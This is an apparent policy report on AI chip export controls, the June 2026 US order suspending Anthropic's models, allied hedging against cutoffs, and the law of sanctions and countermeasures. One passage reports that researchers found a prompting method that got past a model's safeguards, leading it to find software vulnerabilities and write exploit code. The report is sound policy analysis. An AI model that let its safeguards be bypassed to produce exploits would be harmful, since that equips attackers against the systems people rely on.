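The evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories is indirect, because nobody can observe what they would have done with unlimited American chips. Some of the best evidence comes from the laboratories themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China are only about 5.5% of the world's total, though this leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tencent would also have had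 less reason to pay $1.2 billion for chips in someone else's data centre if it could have bought them freely.

Chinese laboratories have still kept close to the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 appeared two years after the first controls and was trained on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. MIRI, which does not want to play down the controls' value, put the gap between the best American and Chinese laboratories at about six months. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model now shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The site is small and does not describe the signs, but its report fits Tan's account of where Alibaba and ByteDance train their models. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens told the site that the training may have happened in data centres outside China.

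The report, if it is right, is also evidence that China still needs American chips. After four years of controls and heavy investment in Chinese alternatives, its best laboratories were still going abroad to use Nvidia chips. Stopping them from renting chips abroad could therefore hurt them more than the controls on sales have, at least until Chinese factories catch up. The November rule is too new to have shown any effect.

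The controls have probably delayed Chinese laboratories by limiting the total number of chips they can use, and the delay looks more like months than years. That may be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals. It would do much less for a coalition that wants nobody to train above a fixed limit, because laboratories could still pass the limit a few months later.

### If China joined the coalition

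China is by far the largest destination for smuggled and rented chips, and its government has no reason to help stop either. When Congress moved to add the three bills to the defence bill, a Chinese embassy spokesman condemned the "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If China joined an AI agreement, its customs officers and police would enforce the limits, and they have powers over Chinese companies that no American agency has. Data centre operators in Southeast Asia would lose their main reason to hide who their customers are. Those still outside the agreement would have much less money and fewer engineers, and they could not turn to Chinese factories for replacement chips.

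If China joined, the MIRI draft's rules would require Chinese owners of smuggled chips to declare them. Few would do so without a promise that the United States would not prosecute them or their suppliers, so the agreement would probably need an amnesty. Inspectors would also need to monitor China's own chip factories, because American export records do not cover their output.

Location checks would need Beijing's consent as well. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a way to track or disable it. They might accept a tracking system that both governments had designed and could inspect, but it would be hard to persuade them to accept an American one. If the Chinese government itself wanted to cheat, the customs officers and police who had been enforcing the agreement would help hide the chips.

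## How governments respond to sudden cutoffs

A laboratory that smuggles chips or opens false accounts still depends on the country that banned it. Its government may decide to end that dependence, and other governments that saw the ban may do the same. Critics therefore argue that connectivity sanctions become weaker each time a country uses them. Chavez argues that every visible cutoff gives foreign customers another reason to replace American cloud and AI services, and that some will eventually choose Chinese ones.

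### When replacing a supplier is worth the cost

Suppose a ministry runs its work on an American cloud service. Moving to a European provider would cost an extra €3 million a year, and a sudden cutoff would do €60 million of damage. Let p be the yearly chance of a cutoff with the American provider and q the chance with the European one. On average, moving saves money if

(p − q) × €60 million > €3 million

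If nobody could cut off the European provider, q would be zero and the ministry should move once p passed 5%. An official who puts p at 1% would stay. If that official then sees an allied country lose an American service overnight and raises the estimate to 6%, moving becomes worth the cost.

The argument therefore depends on how much a cutoff raises p for everyone else. Cutting off a chip smuggler hardly raises p for a Danish hospital, because the hospital doesn't smuggle chips. The argument also depends on q, which might be 4% if the European provider itself relies on American chips and software. The ministry would then spend €3 million a year to avoid an expected loss of €1.2 million.

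### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever they were. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

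The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced this the same day. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Officials thought Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive,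 Dario Amodei, had also resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Anthropic complied but objected. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that recalling models for such flaws would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent process. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit.

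The company was judging its own product, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. If its tests were right, Chinese intelligence could already get from a Chinese model anything this technique would have given it. The tests don't show whether someone might have found a broader bypass that unlocked Mythos's full abilities, which was a more serious danger.

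The legal basis was also new. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on a 2018 power over emerging technologies and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

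### The terms on which access returned

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. According to Bove, the list includes more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners.

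The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

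Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power for their research.

The order worked as pressure on Anthropic within 18 days, but Anthropic is an American company that officials could threaten with criminal penalties. The foreign users who lost access had broken no rule and could do nothing to regain it. They had no warning, and the department could cut them off again. In the ministry example, an order like this raises p for every foreign customer, however well it behaves.

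### The reaction at the G7

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) pointed out that the order treated the six members other than the United States like any other foreign country, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. China lost less because Anthropic had not been selling Claude there.

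French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government switched off access like a light. He also said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

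The European Commission argued that restrictions should not discriminate against trusted partners. The order came as the European Union was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for AI chips and critical minerals (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the "kill switch" showed technological sovereignty had never been an abstract idea. Technological sovereignty is a country's ability to run its important systems without a foreign government's permission.

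In private, allied governments mainly asked to regain access. GMA News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* reported that several raised a plan with Lutnick at the opening dinner to give the advanced models to "trusted partners", either countries or companies. Macron also discussed options with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems.

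Chavez infers that allies want dependable access to American technology more than they want to stop using it. The G7 discussions support that inference for the short term. A government that needs the best model this month has to ask Washington for access, but it can still fund an alternative that will be ready in five years.

### The International Criminal Court

The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In 2025, Khan reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. The news alarmed officials in Brussels while the facts were still in dispute, as Christakis (2025) observed in *When Governments Pull the Plug*. Some members of the European Parliament who had opposed a European cloud changed their minds.

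Washington later sanctioned several judges of the International Criminal Court. One of them, Nicolas Guillou, told Le Monde in November 2025 that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Handelsblatt had reported in October that the court had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

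The court is a good example of the argument about weakening. Washington pressured a few officials, and the whole institution began to leave an American supplier. But the court is small and uses mostly ordinary office software, which already has good substitutes. A government can't replace a frontier AI model or Nvidia's chips nearly as easily.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

In July 2025 the European Union added Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, to its sanctions on Russia because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of it. Within days Nayara lost Outlook, Teams and its other Microsoft services, which the EU apparently had not intended.

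Christakis found no public evidence that the EU had ordered the suspension. An EU listing forbids European companies, including Microsoft's European subsidiaries, from providing "economic resources" to the listed firm, and under the European Commission's guidance, services can count. Microsoft's support staff and systems are spread across countries, so suspending the customer everywhere was probably the safest way to comply.

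Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. India's government said it did not recognise unilateral sanctions. Microsoft restored the services shortly before the hearing and said it was in talks with the EU about continuing them. As in Anthropic's shutdown, a company facing a broad legal duty and little time turned off more than the sender had asked for.

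Christakis gives other examples. In 2019 Adobe announced it would end its services in Venezuela because of an American order, then kept them going after obtaining a licence. In 2022 other banks and technology suppliers abandoned Amsterdam Trade Bank because of American and British sanctions on its Russian parent. The bank went bankrupt although it was solvent and the EU had not sanctioned it.

An Indian company that left Microsoft for a German provider would still be exposed to EU sanctions. Indian customers may therefore see European governments as a risk, just as Europeans see the US government as one.

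### Europe's proposed cloud law

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would sort cloud and AI services for public bodies into four "assurance levels". Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes them:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The infrastructure is in the EU |
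| 2 | The provider can show that it is independent of countries outside the EU |
| 3 | The service meets EU rules on ownership, control and staff |
| 4 | The provider can show and control its whole supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU |

According to Inside Global Tech (2026), nearly every cloud provider selling to the public sector would have to meet level 1, and public bodies would have to use higher levels for sensitive work. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, said one aim was to prevent anyone from having a kill switch over Europe's critical systems.

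The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act was proposed nine days before the order to Anthropic, so the order can't have caused it. The order may have improved the act's chances of passing, but EU countries still disagree about how much they are willing to spend. The act was still a proposal when European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) was updated on 18 November. The EU usually takes one to three years to adopt complex digital laws, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which would put adoption between mid-2027 and mid-2029.

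Critics disagree about what the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would do. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, calls it discriminatory and warns that it would fragment the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). Open Future, a European digital policy group, expects it to mostly preserve the status quo (*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, 2026). One of its complaints is that the draft presents dependence on foreign clouds as a question of sovereignty but handles it with information security rules.

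Pinsent Masons thinks American firms' existing European services may qualify for some of the middle levels. Chavez thinks the draft threatens to shut those firms out, though it would let the Commission certify some non-European providers. Both could be partly right, because the effect depends on who qualifies for the middle levels.

### American companies' response

American cloud companies have tried to keep worried customers by making a cutoff harder. Amazon runs a separate European cloud, staffed by EU residents, that it designed to keep working if the connection to the rest of the world failed. Google sells a version of its cloud that can run with no outside connection. Microsoft has promised to challenge any order to suspend its European operations and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if Microsoft had to stop service.

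Chavez points out that an American sanctions order would override any of these contracts, although they could delay a cutoff and give a customer grounds to contest it. A cloud with no outside connection offers more protection, since nobody can switch it off from America. It would slowly become less secure without updates, but a government would have months or years to find another supplier.

These services weaken a future cutoff even if no customer leaves. An American order against a European ministry that uses Google's disconnected cloud would do little at first, even though the ministry still pays Google. A sender can therefore lose more leverage than its companies' market share suggests.

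### China's replacement of American technology

China has had the longest time to react to American cutoffs. In 2019 the US government restricted exports to Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and Google stopped supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones. Huawei's phone sales outside China collapsed. The company developed its own operating system, HarmonyOS, and in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

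AI chips have followed a similar path more slowly. Beijing's reported limits on H200 imports are some of the best evidence for the argument that cutoffs lose their effect, because Chinese purchases did not return to normal when the United States relaxed its ban.

China's "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015, called for less reliance on foreign technology before the bans began, so the cutoffs probably sped up a change that was already coming. That change is still incomplete, since China's best laboratories reportedly still rely on Nvidia chips in other countries.

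### Announcements and measured changes

The table sorts the responses by how much evidence there is that anyone has changed what they buy or use.

| Response | Timing | Evidence of a change in spending or use |
|---|---|---|
| EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act | Before the order to Anthropic | None yet, because it is not law |
| More French money for domestic AI | Promised at the G7 in June 2026 | A promise |
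| French and German intelligence agencies' partnerships with European companies | Reported a week after the order | A real change of suppliers, of unknown size |
| The court's move to openDesk | Reported October 2025 | One small organisation |
| American companies' sovereign clouds | Mostly since 2025 | Customers keep an American supplier but become harder to cut off |
| China's restrictions on Nvidia purchases | 2026 | Deliveries well below the licensed amounts |

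Intelligence agencies take longer than a week to choose a supplier, so the French and German partnerships probably began before the order. Russia also passed its sovereign internet law years before foreign companies withdrew in 2022. Governments often prepare for a cutoff because they fear one, and they may do so even if the sender has never imposed one.

Christakis reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held more than 72% of the European cloud market in 2025, which suggests that years of European speeches about sovereignty had changed little. This is the best figure for Europe as a whole, but it is only a baseline because it predates the order to Anthropic. Large organisations sign cloud contracts for several years, so even a strong reaction to the order would take time to show.

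Switching AI models can be much quicker. A company that uses Claude through an ordinary API can often send the same requests to another model after a few days of testing. It could also download a model with published weights, which a foreign order could not then take away. Moonshot and DeepSeek have published many of their models, so a Chinese one is often the obvious choice. But a company that switched in June could switch back in July, and many probably did if Fable 5 was better at their work.

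### Whether European ownership helps

Chavez's main objection to Europe's policy is that a European-owned cloud may still run on American chips, software and models. Changing the owner does not remove the US government's power over those inputs, so Europe could spend years and billions of euros for little extra security.

This argument is right about dependence in general but too pessimistic about sudden cutoffs. Closing a cloud account stops work at once, but a European provider that runs a downloaded open-weight model on American chips could serve its customers for years after an embargo began. It would fall behind, but hospitals and tax offices would stay open. In the ministry example, q could be much lower than p for the kind of damage a ministry fears most, even with a largely American supply chain.

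European ownership helps much less with access to the best models. A European cloud can't legally offer Mythos unless Anthropic and Washington allow it, and no European model matches it. At the G7, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, urged democracies to aim for the second most capable AI as well as the first. Until somebody builds that second model, a government that needs the strongest model for its cyber defences can't protect itself from a cutoff by changing its cloud provider.

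### Chavez's rules for cutting off access

Chavez proposes published rules on when Washington may use its powers, since only Washington can limit those powers. The rules would protect allies and trusted partners that keep their own security commitments, focusing on systems such as public services, health care and critical infrastructure.

The US government could cut a partner off only for listed reasons, including sanctions evasion, passing technology to banned users, forbidden military use, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights. Normally it would first state its legal authority, give notice and allow time to fix the problem. It would try milder steps, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover, before a full cutoff. It could move faster in an emergency, but essential public services would keep running even then. If officials were worried about a model's capabilities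 rather than a particular customer, they would have to choose the narrowest restriction that dealt with the danger.

Under the last rule, Lutnick would have had to explain why a flaw in Fable 5 required barring every foreigner from both models. The dispute ended with a new filter, which he might have been able to order.

Chavez would first write the rules into deals under the American AI Exports Program, which supports sales of American AI systems abroad, and later have Congress pass them as law. Permanent statutes grant the power to cut people off, but a president can revoke in a day any promise not to use it. President Trump revoked his predecessor's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office.

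A promise is more convincing when the sender also gives up the means to break it. Chavez's example is GPS. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000 and decided in 2007 to build new satellites that could not degrade it. Europe still built its own system, Galileo, which opened in 2016, and China built BeiDou, so good behaviour by the sender doesn't always prevent hedging. But most phones now use several of these systems together, so the extra satellites made navigation more reliable without dividing the world into separate zones.

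### How hedging could divide the internet

The same distinction applies to fears of a splinternet, a global internet split into national or regional networks that connect poorly or not at all. A French ministry that moves its files from Microsoft to a French provider can still exchange email with anyone. Europe would have more suppliers on the same internet, which has benefits as well as drawbacks.

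The division worsens when governments also require domestic software, storage and filtering, as Russia has done, or when separate suppliers use incompatible standards. Programs written for Nvidia's chips need substantial changes to run on Huawei's. If Chinese and American companies wrote software only for their own countries' chips, a developer in Brazil would have to choose one or pay to support both.

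Christakis thinks a separate technology stack for every country would be wasteful and fragile. Each country would have to pay the same fixed costs, and most would still need foreign updates, certificates and parts. Isolated systems might also get security fixes later than other systems.

For an AI agreement, the main loss would be control over the supply of chips. The coalition would have to persuade or monitor every new supplier that a cutoff helps to create. A country that buys from its own chip factory also has less to lose if the coalition later threatens to cut it off. Cutoffs over unrelated disputes, such as American sanctions on the court, also reduce the coalition's leverage, because a government that leaves American suppliers for one reason will be harder to threaten for another.

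### Whether a treaty procedure would provoke less hedging

Under an AI agreement, a member would know which acts could get it cut off. If the agreement limits the size of training runs, a hospital or a small software company can be almost certain it will never break the limit. A procedure with an inspection, a chance to explain and published conditions for restoring access would reassure them further. The foreign users of Fable 5 had none of these protections. In the ministry example, a good procedure lowers p for states that intend to comply and keeps it high for those that don't.

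That would work only if the agreement also limited what members could do outside it. If the United States could still cut off an ally under its own export laws, the ally would have as much reason to hedge as before. Allies would probably value a promise not to use access to AI chips and models as leverage in other disputes more than the procedure for punishing violations. None of the eight schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten compared is known to contain such a promise, and the United States would be reluctant to give up that freedom.

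Under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China could veto findings against themselves, so a smaller member such as Malaysia might reasonably keep some alternative suppliers.

A few weeks' notice is reasonable before a government cuts off a ministry's email, but a laboratory could use the same weeks to finish a forbidden training run or copy its model weights back to its own country. An agreement could deal with this by requiring notice before restricting any service, except for the temporary pause that Baker and colleagues propose, which would take effect immediately. Pausing one cluster would give other customers little reason to change suppliers.

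States outside an AI agreement would be the hardest to reassure. The EU followed its published procedure when it sanctioned Nayara, and all its member states agreed, but India still regarded the sanctions as unilateral because it had no part in the decision. Non-members would probably see the coalition's penalties the same way, however fair the procedure was for members. They would also have the strongest reason to build their own chips and models, and would be the states whose progress the coalition most wanted to prevent.

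## Who could lawfully order a cutoff

India refused to recognise the European Union's sanctions on Nayara because it regarded them as unilateral. It could not have raised that objection to sanctions ordered by the UN Security Council, whose decisions bind every member state. Article 41 of the United Nations Charter lets the Council order measures short of force, including the interruption of "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The wording dates from 1945, but "other means" easily covers the internet.

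Before the UN Security Council can order a cutoff, it must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It could plausibly decide that a forbidden training run threatens the peace, since it has treated nuclear tests that way. Members must carry out the order even if it conflicts with another treaty, because the UN Charter takes priority. A country that suffers special economic problems as a result may consult the Council about them under Article 50.

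A Security Council order under Article 41 needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. A Council member must abstain from voting on its own dispute when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter, but not when it votes on an order under Article 41, which is in Chapter VII. The United States and China, whose laboratories are the most able to train a dangerous model, could therefore each veto a cutoff aimed at them or at a friendly government.

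The UN Security Council would be more useful against a country without a permanent member's protection. It unanimously imposed sanctions on North Korea after the country's 2006 nuclear test, although North Korea had already left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council could likewise sanction a state outside an AI agreement.

### Telecommunications treaties

A coalition that acts without the Council has to comply with its members' other treaties. The main one for network cutoffs is the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency to which nearly every state belongs. The constitution is surprisingly permissive. Article 34 lets a member cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws. Article 35 lets it suspend all international service, or only service with certain countries or for certain kinds of traffic,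 including traffic that passes through its territory. The member must immediately notify the others through the ITU's secretary-general, but it doesn't have to give a reason.

Germany could therefore order carriers in Frankfurt to stop exchanging traffic with Russia without breaking Article 35, as long as it gave notice. Under Article 36, members accept no responsibility towards users, so a Russian company couldn't use the constitution to claim damages. A coalition that arranged such cutoffs jointly would also be bound by Article 42, which forbids special arrangements that conflict with the constitution by causing technical harm to other members' services.

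These rules cover communications links, not chip sales or cloud accounts. Any promises about those are more likely to be in trade agreements.

### Countermeasures

Most connectivity sanctions don't breach any international obligation. For example, a government has no general duty to sell AI chips to another country, so it can lawfully refuse. Lawyers call unfriendly but lawful acts like this retorsion, and the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body that codifies international law, includes embargoes among them.

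The position is different if the sender has promised access. Suppose two members of an AI agreement also have a trade treaty that opens their cloud markets to each other, and one of them trains a model above the limit. If the other closes its cloud to the violator's companies, it breaks the trade treaty. It may still do so as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make a violator comply. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility set the conditions for countermeasures. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat many of them as stating customary law.

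A government can lawfully take a countermeasure only in response to an actual breach. If it acts on mistaken intelligence, it is responsible for breaking its own obligations. It must also call on the violator to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It can act before the announcement if waiting would defeat the purpose, as when a state might empty its foreign bank accounts before anyone could freeze them. A laboratory that can copy its model out of a rented data centre in minutes poses the same problem, so immediately pausing its account would probably qualify for this exception.

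The measure must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the rights involved. In a dispute arbitrated in 1978, France had stopped Pan Am from changing to a different-sized plane in London, and the United States had responded with an order suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American measure was harsher, but the arbitrators did not find it clearly disproportionate, partly because the dispute raised a wider principle of air transport policy. In 1997, the International Court of Justice found Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, which followed Hungary's abandonment of a joint dam project, disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

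Denying chips to a state that misused them resembles the airline case. Deleting a country's domain from the internet's shared root zone seems closer to the river diversion case, though the comparison is untested.

A sender may use countermeasures to induce compliance but not to punish. It should choose a reversible measure where it can, and must stop once the violator has complied and repaired the harm. Closing a cloud account is reversible only if the provider keeps the customer's data. Countermeasures may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with an embassy's archives and documents. Some embassies may store those on commercial clouds, so a broad cloud ban would need to exempt embassies.

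It is less clear which governments may respond. A training run in one country may not injure any other country in particular. Article 42 of the Commission's articles treats every party as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all of them, as a breach of a disarmament treaty can. Breaching a compute limit would probably qualify. If it did not, members would be responding in a common interest. The Commission called state practice on such responses "embryonic" and left open whether they are lawful. White, in *Countermeasures and Sanctions*, considers the law relatively clear for states' countermeasures and for sanctions by international organisations. A loose coalition punishing an outsider on the world's behalf does not fit well into either category.

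### Members and non-parties

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. A non-party that trains above the limit has not breached the treaty, so other states cannot justify a cutoff as a countermeasure. They may still withhold anything they were already free to withhold, but they must honor their commitments to the non-party under other agreements.

| Measure | Against a member that broke the agreement | Against a non-party |
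|---|---|---|
| Refusing chips or cloud services that nobody promised | Lawful | Lawful |
| Stopping supplies promised in the AI agreement | Lawful if the agreement provides for it, or as a countermeasure | Does not arise |
| Breaking a promise in a trade treaty | Possible as a countermeasure, unless the trade treaty rules that out | Unlawful unless the trade treaty has an exception that applies |
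| Suspending international telecommunications | Allowed by the ITU constitution, with notice | The same, if the non-party is an ITU member |

Governments usually defend export controls under the World Trade Organization's exception for essential security interests. A WTO panel held in 2019 that panels can review a government's use of this exception.

The weak legal position against non-parties matters more for the MIRI draft's forcible measures, which are its last resort after sanctions. Scher and colleagues base these measures on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, although some governments claim a right to act against an imminent attack. Members promise not to retaliate against one another, but that promise can't bind a non-party whose data centre they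 bomb. Members can refuse to sell chips to a non-party without invoking self-defence.

### Harm to third countries

The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, publishes fictional cases that show how international law might apply. In its *Scenario 24*, State A responds to protests by ordering its networks to stop exchanging traffic with other countries. Its neighbour, State B, has a single internet provider, which depends on a network in A. Much of B's population goes offline, and its hospitals, banks and police can do only part of their work. A knew this would happen, warned nobody and did nothing to reduce the damage.

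The analysis concludes that the ITU constitution entitled A to suspend its service but that A broke the duty to give notice. Egypt also suspended service without the required notice in 2011, and the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of law and cyber operations, still considered the suspension within Egypt's rights. The ITU cannot enforce the outcome of a dispute.

B's stronger complaint is that the outage interfered with its government's work and so violated its sovereignty, even though A did not intend that. Britain rejects this argument because it does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. B might also claim compensation under the principle of liability for cross-border harm, best known from a 1941 arbitration over damage in the United States from a Canadian smelter's fumes. Lawyers disagree about whether that principle covers an internet outage, which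 usually causes no physical damage.

The International Law Commission says a countermeasure excuses a broken promise only towards the violator. If a coalition member ordered its carriers to disconnect a target, and this broke a promise of transit to a third country, that country could still complain. A third country that had been promised nothing would have to bear lost trade and other indirect effects.

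Kazakhstan's connections slowed after Cogent left Russia in 2022, but this would be a weak basis for a legal claim. Cogent seems to have made its own decision, and slower connections are much less serious than a national outage. Still, a coalition would be wise to check which neighbours depend on a target's networks and arrange other routes for them before a cutoff.

### Human rights

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information across borders. Governments may restrict this freedom only where necessary, for example to protect national security. A UN special rapporteur concluded in 2017 that network shutdowns "invariably fail to meet the standard of necessity". On that view, Iran's 2026 shutdown violated its people's rights.

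It is harder to say whether a foreign government that cut off Iranians would have violated the covenant. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought a state has these duties abroad only where it physically controls the person or territory. A minority thought it was enough for the state to control a person's ability to use the right. CCDCOE prefers the minority view because states can now violate rights from a distance. Under the majority view, the covenant would give people in the target country little protection, however complete the cutoff.

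The Commission cites a 1997 comment by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers sanctions by individual states as well as by the Security Council. The committee distinguished pressure on a governing elite from suffering inflicted on the most vulnerable, which supports exemptions for health care and ordinary communication. But the comment interprets the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which the United States has signed but never ratified. China has ratified it, but not the covenant on civil and political rights, which binds the United States. Because the two countries most likely to lead an AI coalition are not bound by the same covenant, the coalition would need to write its own exemptions.

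### Domestic powers

Most orders that actually cut someone off come from a single government and apply to companies under its own law. Chavez explains that American sanctions rest mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which the Treasury can forbid American firms to deal with a listed person or organisation. The president must first declare a national emergency over a foreign threat. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can restrict technology by destination, use or type of user, including by nationality, as it did in the June order to Anthropic. The department's rules let it revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

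Other statutes apply directly to communications networks. The Federal Communications Commission revoked the American licence of China Telecom, a Chinese state-owned carrier, in 2021. If the Security Council ordered a cutoff, the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 would let the president interrupt communications to carry it out.

In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using the emergency powers act to regulate trade in "informational materials" such as books and films, and in 1994 it extended the exemption to any format or medium. When President Trump tried to ban the Chinese video app TikTok in 2020, two federal judges blocked him, finding that the restrictions probably violated this exemption. Congress passed a separate law in 2024 to force a sale or a ban.

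The exemption could protect a foreign AI model in the same way. The Treasury reads it as covering works that are complete when the transaction takes place. A file of published weights arguably fits that description, but an answer that a chatbot writes on request may not. Because the question is unsettled, a coalition that wanted the United States to keep out a non-party's AI services might need Congress to pass a new law.

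Withholding American models is easier, because the exemption doesn't protect items whose export the government controls on national security grounds. But export controls generally don't apply to software that its developer has already published.

Foreign customers have little chance of overturning an export order in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and arguments that officials exceeded their powers. A cutoff can be lawful under US law while breaking a promise to another country, and the people it affects may have no forum in which to challenge it on either ground.

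### What an AI agreement would have to include

Members of an AI agreement can settle much of this among themselves in advance. The text could list the services that members may deny after a finding of breach and state that denying them does not violate the members' other treaties with one another. It could also require each member to pass the domestic laws it needs to enforce a denial. Otherwise, a government could vote for a penalty but lack the power to order its cloud companies to comply.

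Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council reviews each "Protective Action", meaning sabotage, seizure or attack. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can penalise the government responsible as it would any other violator.

Read literally, this clause doesn't cover the trade restrictions and economic sanctions that should come first. A member could raise a complaint about sanctions under the draft's general dispute procedure, but a non-party could not. The penalties governments are most likely to use would thus have the weakest review. The drafters could fix this by extending the review clause to every denial of chips or services and setting a deadline for each decision.

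The reviewers are a harder problem, because the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. The World Trade Organization has stricter rules, under which independent panels judge complaints and members need authorisation before they retaliate. But the United States has blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing. An AI agreement would need arbitrators whose appointment no single member could block. It could let members pause a suspected training run immediately but require the arbitrators' approval to extend the pause.

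Non-parties would still not have consented to the arrangement, but it could give them a hearing. Article 32 of the UN Charter requires the Security Council to invite any state that is party to a dispute under discussion to take part without a vote. A similar clause would let an accused non-party challenge the evidence before the coalition cut off its network access. A guilty government would probably not attend, but an innocent one could clear itself by admitting inspectors.

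## Whether exclusion changes a government's conduct: the record of SWIFT

A lawful cutoff may still fail to change what the target does. The best-known attempts to change a government's conduct through cutoffs involve payments. The European Union has barred SWIFT from serving listed banks in Iran since 2012, except for a period after the nuclear deal, and in Russia since 2022. A French finance minister called exclusion from SWIFT "the financial nuclear weapon". Supporters often cite Iran, which signed the nuclear deal three years after its listed banks lost access, as proof that exclusion works.

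### What a bank loses

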